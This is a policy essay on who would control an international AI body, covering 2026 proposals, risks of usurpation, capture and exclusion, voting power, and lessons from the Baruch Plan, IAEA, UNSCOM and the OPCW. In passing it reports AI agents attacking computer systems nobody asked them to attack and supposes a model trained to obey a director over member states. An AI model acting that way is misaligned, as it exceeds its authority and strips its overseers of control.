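# Who would control an international AI body: seizure of power, capture by states, and which countries would trust it

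## What an international AI body could do, and three fears about it

An international AI body is an organisation through which states jointly study, inspect, license or build advanced artificial intelligence. The United Nations already has a scientific panel and a discussion forum on AI, but no global organisation can order a company to stop training a model. Proposals for a stronger body differ in what it could do and how much control its member states would give up. States keep the final say in an intergovernmental body, while a supranational body can bind its members even when some of them object.

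*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight functions that international AI institutions might perform, from safety research to control over chips and models, and matched them to precedents such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. In 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies and some twenty governments were among those asking for such an institution.

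### The calls of 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a summit in Delhi in February that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. On 4 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a post about AI systems that design their own successors. Scientific American quotes the company as saying the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", meaning work on the most capable current systems. The trade publication EM360Tech reports that Anthropic would require well-resourced developers in several countries to take part, and clear terms for when a pause begins, when it ends and who checks compliance.

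OpenAI's own plan, *Built for broad benefit*, followed four days later. In it, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They mention slowing but never pausing, though a strict enough slowdown would have much the same effect. They do not specify who would belong to the organisation, how members would vote or who would decide when a slowdown was needed.

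Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they backed the idea but did not help fill in the details. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development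 "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

The most direct request for a new institution came on 21 September, when the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating one that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, lists Kenya and South Africa among the signatories, but not the United States or China, the two dominant AI powers. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to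 Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

### Four kinds of body, from weakest to strongest

A scientific panel gathers evidence and publishes it. Ho and colleagues compare their version to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and expect politicisation to be one of its main problems. Panel members cannot stop anyone from doing anything, but they could misuse their standing, for instance by playing down a danger that embarrasses a powerful government. Outside scientists can contradict them, which limits the damage. This is harder in AI than in climate science because private companies largely own the technical evaluations of how models behave, as researchers at the London policy institute Chatham House point out.

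An inspectorate checks whether developers keep to agreed rules. Its staff might need to enter data centres, read training records and test models before release. Some checks could require the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Inspectors with this access could pass secrets to their home governments, or search one country more thoroughly than another. Supporters compare the job with aviation safety or nuclear inspection, but SiliconANGLE (2026) observes that inspectors can physically examine aircraft and enrichment plants, whereas companies train frontier models inside data centres with little outside visibility. An AI inspectorate would therefore need extensive access to be useful, and greater access would make any leak more damaging.

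A licensing authority decides who may train the most powerful models. Training takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so the authority could enforce its decisions largely by controlling who gets the chips and what they run on them. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already use export controls to keep certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Ho and colleagues suggest exploring international control of such inputs in the longer term, if dangerous systems come within reach of many people, but they warn of serious trade-offs because the same hardware has many harmless uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, goes further and proposes that states halt dangerous advances in capability while people keep the safe AI applications they have now. Officials would then have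 to decide which advances are dangerous, and they could abuse that discretion to deny chips to a disfavoured country or to protect established companies from newcomers in the name of safety.

A sole developer, at the top of the scale, would be an international project with a monopoly on building the most advanced AI. It would hold the model weights itself. If it succeeded, it would own the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, and perhaps superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human or human organisation. That could give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and some fear that such a project would turn into a world government. The other three bodies would depend on national governments to act on their findings or orders, but the people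 in charge of a superintelligence might not need anyone's help.

The stronger powers also depend on the weaker ones. A sole developer needs a licensing authority to stop everyone else from building, and a licensing authority needs inspectors to detect unlicensed work. The strongest body could therefore be misused in all the ways the weaker ones could, as well as in its own.

### Usurpation, capture and exclusion

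Usurpation happens when the body, its leaders or its staff use the power entrusted to them to rule beyond their mandate. Suppose the director of a joint AI project has engineers train its model to obey the director over the governing council. The member states could still vote, but their votes would have no effect. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, explain why AI makes usurpation easier. Rulers and company heads have always depended on officers, officials or board members who could desert them, but loyal AI systems could carry out a leader's orders without them. This argument rests on a mechanism rather than past cases, because no international AI body has yet had power worth usurping.

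Capture means that a state, coalition or company steers the body to its own ends while the formal rules stay in place. For example, a state that leads a standards forum could have the tests written so that its own companies' models pass and a rival's fail. In July Altman proposed a forum of this kind, a "US-led international forum" to set standards and assess risks (quoted in it-daily's *Global rules for artificial intelligence*). OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote about laying the groundwork for a US-led global framework in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026).

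Companies could also capture such a body. At the June summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, AI executives asked governments to share certain oversight responsibilities with them through a common standards framework, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The commentary recommends accepting the offer only if government and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. At the same summit, Altman told the leaders "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance*. Critics have scrutinized the companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly made a confidential stock-market filing days before its June post. Karpf (2026),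 in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarks that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. None of this proves bad faith, since someone can believe in a danger and also profit from the remedy, but it is a good reason to keep the companies from writing the rules alone.

Exclusion means that countries have no real say in the body or no fair share of what it provides, and some may refuse to join as a result. Altman's forum would make technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". If a country rejected rules it had no part in writing, its hospitals could lose access to the best diagnostic model. The fear is strongest in the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which do not act as one bloc. Most of them have no frontier AI of their own and, as Chatham House notes, depend on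 technology from the United States or China. Proposals often address this fear through benefit-sharing, a promise that countries outside a project will receive part of its gains. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, instead called for every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

Even modest proposals can feed this suspicion. Amodei recommends pacing partly because developers could do the safety work without giving up "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That reassures an American audience, but a reader in Nairobi or Jakarta may take it as a plan to keep countries in their current positions in AI.

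Protecting against one of these fears can worsen another. An independent director with a long term and a secure budget is harder for a great power to capture, but is also better placed to seize power. Close supervision by the largest members restrains the director, but it also gives those members most of what they would need to capture the body.

### The dilemma of strength

If an international body could stop a training run in California or Shanghai, whoever controlled it could stop a rival's run and let their own continue. States would therefore compete hard to choose its director, staff its inspection teams and draft its definitions. If the body could only advise, or inspect by invitation, there would be much less reason to capture it, but a government or company determined to race ahead could ignore it.

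Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. The UN generally cannot override sovereign states on technology, and because it usually decides by consensus, its agreements tend to be weakened until every member will accept them. Chatham House's researchers think that durable governance may come only after a crisis. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September towards an incident hotline with China, which may well be useful but would not restrain either country.

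There is no direct evidence from AI for the first half, because no AI body has had that much power. The argument rests on incentives, which apply from the founding negotiations onwards. A body meant to restrain the United States and China needs both as members, and each could demand concessions for joining, such as a veto, a say over senior posts, or limits on what inspectors may see. A state could use a veto to protect itself from a body captured by its rivals, but also to stop the body from doing its job.

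The dilemma is less strict than the slogan suggests, because a body can be strong in different ways. If a licensing authority relies on national governments to carry out its orders, they can disobey it once someone captures it, though they can also disobey it when it is right. Governments could not stop a sole developer with a working superintelligence by refusing to cooperate. The danger therefore jumps once the body can act without its members, rather than rising evenly along the scale from panel to monopoly.

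### Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

Voting rules are a standard protection against capture, but they are easy to misread. Some organisations use weighted voting, in which members' votes differ in size, usually based on money paid in or on use. A member's influence depends on its voting power, meaning how often its vote decides the result, so a member with 49 per cent of the votes does not necessarily have 49 per cent of the influence.

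The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is one way to measure a member's voting power. It counts the winning coalitions that would lose if that member withdrew, then divides this count by the sum of all members' counts.

Take a body with three members. A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a decision needs 51.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Members whose withdrawal makes it lose |
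|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

B and C together have only 50 votes and lose. The table shows five decisive withdrawals, three by A, one by B and one by C, so their indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power, because A can win with either of them and neither can win without A.

The threshold matters as much as the votes. If it rises from 51 to 52, the coalition of A and C fails. A and B are then decisive in both of the remaining winning coalitions, so each has an index of 1/2, and C's index drops to zero even though it keeps its vote. If the threshold rises to 100, every member has a veto and an index of 1/3. A government invited to join an AI body should therefore work out which coalitions could win before judging its power by its share of the votes.

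The index counts all coalitions alike, although in practice some allies nearly always vote together and some rivals never do. It also leaves out power outside the vote, such as the power to draft proposals or to cripple the body by leaving. For example, a country that supplies most of the chips has leverage that counting coalitions doesn't measure.

### The same power without the body

These fears have to be weighed against what happens if nobody founds such a body. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a case in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people, in a way that entrenches itself and that nobody can meaningfully reverse. A company or a state could meet this definition as well as an international organisation could, and companies and states already have a head start. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent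 of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

AI companies face only weak checks. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Public regulators have few resources by comparison. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which according to Chatham House is less than a major private laboratory spends in a week. Nighat Dad, a former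 member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies and the governments of the countries where they are based can slow AI development.

A single state could end up with the power instead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a very rapid jump to superintelligence could give one country a decisive advantage over its rivals, and that fear of this might be enough to start a war. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and that others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. If the doubters are right, an international body would be less urgent, though the risks of misuse and accidents would remain.

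Most governments may have more to gain from an international body than Washington or Beijing does. They have no vote on OpenAI's board, in the US Congress or in the Chinese leadership, so a seat in a flawed organisation, even with an index of 1/5, may give them more power than they have now. But the several companies and two rival states that now hold power check one another to some degree. A panel or an inspectorate would monitor them without ending that rivalry, whereas a sole developer would end it, so anyone who proposes one has to show that its internal checks would be better than the competition it replaces.

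## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an offer of international control that was refused

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed handing the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry to an international authority and eventually giving up its bombs. The authority would have been a supranational body, closer to the sole developer envisioned in AI proposals than to an inspectorate. The Soviet Union refused. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the episode as a rare moment when influential people in the state with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

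### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to Baruch's speech

The plan began in a US government committee under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state. Its five consultants were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They first considered the obvious scheme, in which states promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they comply, and unanimously rejected it.

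The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would fail, mainly because of national rivalry. Peaceful and military work share many of the same steps, so a state could run a legal plant and switch to weapons late. As long as states ran such plants themselves, each would suspect its rivals of cheating and be tempted to start a secret programme of its own. Inspection would also be hard to staff. A single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the engineers they were watching, and good scientists would not want the job.

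The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that turned them into bomb material, and do its own research. It would license safer activities, such as small research reactors, to states and companies. This would make inspection much simpler, because anyone else who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose they gave. The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, which meant the Authority would have one material to watch above all.

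Barnard and colleagues also planned for a government seizing the Authority's plants. They wanted plants and stockpiles spread among nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could take over the ones on theirs. The Authority would have a token guard at most, and a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would supervise it much as committees of Congress supervise American agencies. The Authority itself would have struggled to seize power, because it would have had no army and its plants would have been on national territory.

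Bernard Baruch, who had advised presidents since the First World War, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He kept most of the design, though he spoke of "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. His largest change was to have the treaty fix penalties in advance for having a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants or interfering with its work. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate penalties.

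Baruch also wanted to remove the veto. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block sanctions, including sanctions against itself. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said in the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He argued that there would be no time for a long debate, since a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

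### Who would give up power first

Under both versions of the plan, the Authority would begin with raw materials, go on to industrial plants and reach explosives last. Acheson's committee noted that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but declined to say when. Baruch promised that production would stop and existing bombs would be disposed of once a control system and punishments for violations were working.

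This order was deliberate. Barnard and colleagues required that if the plan collapsed, a nation such as the United States should still be in a "relatively secure position, compared to any other nation". They assured American readers that the plan met this requirement throughout the transition, because plants for making bomb material would remain on American soil. But any schedule that kept the United States more secure than its rivals at every possible point of failure also kept the Soviet Union less secure. The consultants partly recognised this, writing that until the Authority built plants elsewhere, other countries could rely only on America's peaceful purposes or on secret programmes of their own.

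On 19 June, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb first (Gromyko 1946, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*). Only the United States had the bomb at the time. According to a US government chronology published by ICAAD, states would have had to destroy their stocks within three months of ratification, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping the veto.

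The two schedules would have left the parties in very different positions if cooperation had broken down early.

| Order of steps | What the United States would have | What the Soviet Union would have |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch: control first, bombs last | Its bombs, its plants and new knowledge of Soviet uranium | No bombs, and mines that foreigners had surveyed |
| Gromyko: bombs first, control later | No bombs, but the plants and skill to make more | No bombs, and a programme that nobody had inspected |

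Gromyko pressed the point before the Security Council on 14 February 1947. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947) records his complaint that the American proposals postponed a ban indefinitely and protected a monopoly, while the United States used its continued production of bombs to put pressure on other countries. He wanted states to sign the ban at once and work out controls afterwards, and he compared this to the existing ban on poison gas in war. The comparison was weak because the gas ban covered use, and no state had to prove that it had destroyed its stocks. He had also told a committee in July 1946 that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*. An American official could reasonably conclude that the controls promised under his plan might never arrive.

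Each side had a sound objection to the order of steps the other proposed. Alternating the steps, with some bombs destroyed for each set of mines opened, might have helped, but the United States could later rebuild its bombs, while the Soviet Union could not make its uranium locations secret again once foreign surveyors had seen them.

The Americans were also offering to give up a lead they expected to lose. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials who later sat on Acheson's committee, had put the American and British lead at three or four years at most. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival up to a year on a five-year programme. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 without help from the plan.

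### The majority that Moscow feared

The Soviet government also had to consider who would run the Authority. In a speech on 5 March 1947, Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority in the control body and would not entrust its economy to it (UN Security Council, *Security Council official records, 2nd year*, 1947).

Was he right about the majority? Neither Baruch nor the consultants had settled how the Authority would vote, but we can get a rough idea by sorting the 55 countries that belonged to the UN at the end of 1946 by their likely sympathies.

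| Group | Votes |
|---|---|
| United States and the 20 Latin American republics | 21 |
| Western and northern Europe, with Greece and Turkey | 11 |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa | 4 |
| Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia | 6 |
| Other states in Asia, Africa and the Middle East | 13 |

With one vote per country, the first three groups had 36 votes, and 28 made a majority. A two-thirds rule would have required 37, so the Soviet group could have blocked a decision only if all thirteen remaining states joined it. Those thirteen included the Philippines and China, whose government was then friendly to Washington. This grouping is crude, since Latin American governments did not always follow the United States and Sweden was neutral, but the Soviet Union would have needed very many defections to win any vote.

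*U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported the Atomic Energy Commission's vote of 30 December 1946 on a report based on the American plan. The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote doesn't show that Washington controlled the other nine. The Canadian delegate had worked to bring the sides together, and the Dutch delegate suggested voting on the veto clauses separately, then dropped the idea. But a state that expects to lose every important vote has little reason to care whether the majority is following orders or voting for what it believes.

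Gromyko accepted that the control body could decide its daily work, including inspections, by majority, and wanted unanimity among the great powers only for sanctions. Even there, Baruch's clause would have gained the Americans little, because punishing the Soviet Union would have risked war however the vote went. The Commission's report also recognised that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence, which no veto could remove. Gromyko's February speech shows that the order of disarmament still divided the two sides as deeply as the veto did, although Kihss called the veto the only major point of difference.

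The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto. By June 1948 the United States was proposing to suspend the Commission's work. The UN dissolved it in 1952, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957.

### Whether the offer was sincere, and whether any version could have passed

The foreword to the US House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study, *The Baruch Plan*, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at international control. Zaidi and Dafoe are more doubtful. They find that support for radical schemes could be "tenuous and cynical", and that by mid-1946, around the time of Baruch's speech, the US administration had given up whatever hope it had.

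Both judgements may be right about different people. The consultants spent seven weeks on the problem and were frank about what their country would lose, which suggests they did not intend their work as propaganda. The officials above them left open the date for ending bomb production, so they could support the plan knowing that they might never have to give anything up.

Similar doubts apply to Moscow. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. Its editors add that the two men may not have thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. If so, a firm date for destroying the American bombs would have answered Gromyko's best argument but would not have won Soviet consent.

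Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. They point to mistrust that had been growing since early 1945 and to conflicting interests around the world. They also warn that this is a single case, that one large shock might have changed the outcome, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that international control must fail. We can learn more from the arguments over timing and votes, because they would arise between any two rivals when one is ahead.

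### What carries over to AI

Writers on AI often cite the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that researchers tend to treat the plan as a warning, though some also use it to show that radical proposals can get a serious hearing. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. It adds that the sovereignty given up in arms control is largely symbolic. That is hard to accept in this case, since the Soviet Union would have handed its uranium to a body in which it could expect to be outvoted.

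Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly over superintelligence. The IAEA's survival gives this some support, although a measure that states will accept may still be too weak. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the precedents for their own draft treaty show that such mechanisms are feasible but do not guarantee that they will work.

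The Baruch Plan is an imperfect parallel for AI. In 1946 the US government owned every atomic bomb. American companies lead in AI today, but Chinese developers also train powerful models, and private firms do most of the development in both countries. The US government could not simply offer OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to an international body as it could offer Oak Ridge, which it owned. But China's AI programme is advanced enough that stopping it would be worth a concession, which was not true of the Soviet bomb programme in 1946. The two governments could at least agree to halt on the same day.

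Inspectors would have a harder task with AI than with atomic weapons. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, and Hatz describes several proposals that build on this. Inspectors can count chips and find large data centres, but the same chips run search engines and hospital software, so their presence would not signal danger as clearly as the 1946 consultants were counting on. Model weights would be even harder to inspect, because a developer could delete them in front of an inspector and keep a copy. Gromyko's proposal to destroy weapons first and establish control later would therefore be even less credible for AI than it was for bombs.

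A joint halt would not require anyone to disarm first, but the leader would stay ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. Moving the strongest models to an international project would raise the American problem of 1946 again. The leader would want proof that inspection worked before it handed anything over, while its rivals would have to open their data centres before the leader had given anything up. Spreading the project's sites among countries, as Barnard and colleagues proposed for nuclear plants, would offer less protection than it would have for those plants. Baruch expected a seized plant to take up to a year to produce a bomb, whereas a government that seized a data centre with the weights inside could run the model at once.

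Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limited the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from restraint. AI may not reach that point in the same way. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, but they see no obvious plateau for AI. If there is none, the leading country would always have something to gain by delaying its own concessions.

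## Arms inspection agencies: unequal duties, espionage and pressure on directors

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for the much weaker IAEA, which President Eisenhower had proposed in 1953. Its inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but the agency does not run the world's uranium mines or enrichment plants. If a government does divert material, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council but has few ways to punish it. It is an intergovernmental body whose Board can declare a state in breach over that state's objections but cannot force the state to admit inspectors.

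The IAEA, Sam Altman's model for an AI body, has operated for almost seventy years. Powerful members have also put pressure on two newer inspectorates, one for Iraq and one for chemical weapons. The histories of these three agencies are much better evidence about capture than anything yet available from AI.

### Who sits on the IAEA's Board and who pays

Every member state of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) attends the annual General Conference, but a Board of 35 governors makes most of the decisions. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", then adds the most advanced country in any of eight world regions that the ten do not cover, which fills 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, with a quota for each region, and they cannot run again for the following term.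 Each governor has one vote, and nobody has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds.

Designated members can stay for as long as the Board keeps choosing them. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) quotes an American description of "11 de facto permanent members" from the 1969–70 talks. India later took a designated seat itself, but in 1956 its delegate had warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, the result would be "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" so far.

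African states had more reason to complain. The first designated member for Africa and the Middle East was South Africa, then under apartheid. Negotiators had informally agreed that the region would also get two elected seats, but in 1957 the General Conference elected Egypt and passed over Morocco. In 1961 the Conference approved an amendment to give the region more seats, but at the same session again failed to elect an African country. Ghana and Tunisia attended the following year as observers without a vote, which a few governors called "second-class membership".

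The Board has grown from 23 seats to 35 since then. The General Conference approved a further increase to 43 in 1999, but two-thirds of members must accept it before it takes effect, as the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI* explains. By 2025, only 68 of the required 120 had accepted it. Twelve members belong to no regional group and so cannot stand for election. Kazakhstan, which mines more uranium than any other country, tried for three decades to join one before the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 conference. Mayhew finds that developing countries have mostly pressed for a larger Board, while developed countries have mostly resisted or stalled.

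*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million goes to verification. The United States is the largest payer, with a base rate of 25 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The United States and China together supply 45 per cent of the budget and increasingly pay late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. The EU complained that €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025, was still outstanding. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind, so a large payer can put financial pressure on the agency for a long time without losing its vote. Voluntary donations cover much of the rest of the agency's work, and they may give donors too much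 say over its priorities, according to the Korea Times column.

### Five states with different duties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, gave the IAEA most of its inspection work. Under the treaty, a country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, and any other country has to join as a non-nuclear one. Five countries qualified as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

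| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | May keep theirs, but may not pass them on | May not make or acquire any |
| IAEA inspection | Voluntary, at sites they choose to offer | Compulsory, for all their nuclear material |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith, with no deadline | The same duty, but no weapons to give up |
| Peaceful nuclear technology | A right to use it | A right to use it |

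India has always refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became the country's foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in *Foreign Affairs*. Brazil objected for similar reasons and stayed out until 1998. China also denounced the treaty as discriminatory for years, then joined in 1992 as one of the five countries it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

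Critics also say the five have not kept their side of the bargain. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but the treaty is more than fifty years old and all five are modernising their arsenals. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. In May 2026 the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds the members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

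Nearly every country joined anyway, which is the best reply to the charge of discrimination. A state without the bomb benefits a good deal if its neighbours don't have one either, and inspection lets it check. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Members also get help with cancer treatment, farming and energy through a technical cooperation programme, for which the IAEA expects to have €129.1 million in 2026. Twenty countries joined the agency in the ten years to 2025. Poorer members long paid a reduced share of inspection costs, though that discount has nearly gone.

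This reply persuades me about the gains but not about fairness. Joining shows only that a government preferred membership to staying out, and staying out was a serious disadvantage because the main nuclear exporters have since 1992 generally refused to supply countries that do not accept full inspection. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which had never signed the treaty and had tested nuclear bombs. A country that had kept the rules for decades could fairly ask what it had gained by doing so.

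### UNSCOM and American intelligence

The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq hid a great deal, so the inspectors needed surveillance flights, interception equipment and specialists that only governments could supply. Governments also lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors and kept paying them.

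In January 1999 American officials told *The New York Times* that US spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's inspection teams. Two months later Barton Gellman reported in *The Washington Post* that US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system UNSCOM used to relay pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites. UNSCOM's leaders did not know about the equipment, which picked up Iraqi military communications.

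UNSCOM had also run its own eavesdropping operation to learn how Iraqi guards were moving weapons and papers ahead of its inspectors. Scott Ritter, a former US marine who led many of the searches, said that Washington took over the operation in 1998 and that UNSCOM lost control of the resulting intelligence. The same Iraqi security services hid the weapons and protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone who studied them for disarmament also learned how to find him. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's head until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States had tried to use inspections to follow Saddam's movements.

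In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included those security services. Iraq never let UNSCOM back. A year later the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, which employed its inspectors directly so that they would answer to the UN rather than their home governments.

This is one of the clearest known cases of capture, since officials of the country responsible confirmed part of it. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and it was partly right, although it also used the accusation to protect real secrets. UNSCOM also destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons, and in 1995 it got Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme it had denied having. An inspectorate can evidently find real violations while being used by one member for spying.

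### The removal of José Bustani

A powerful state can also try to remove an agency's director. The Brazilian diplomat José Bustani became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 1997, and its members re-elected him unanimously in 2000. In early 2002 the United States demanded that he resign, accusing him of mismanagement and a confrontational style. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war. John Bolton, the State Department official who led the campaign against him, has maintained that Bustani was simply incompetent.

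Bustani refused to resign, so the United States called for a special session of the member states. The United States paid 22 per cent of the organisation's budget, and delegates worried that the organisation might collapse without that money. On 22 April 2002, 48 countries voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Dismissal required two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so the motion passed easily. The OPCW had 145 members at the time, so the votes of about a third of them were enough to remove its director.

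Bustani took the case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003, a year after his successor took office, the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that if members could remove the head of an organisation at will, international officials would be exposed to political pressure and could not work independently. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages.

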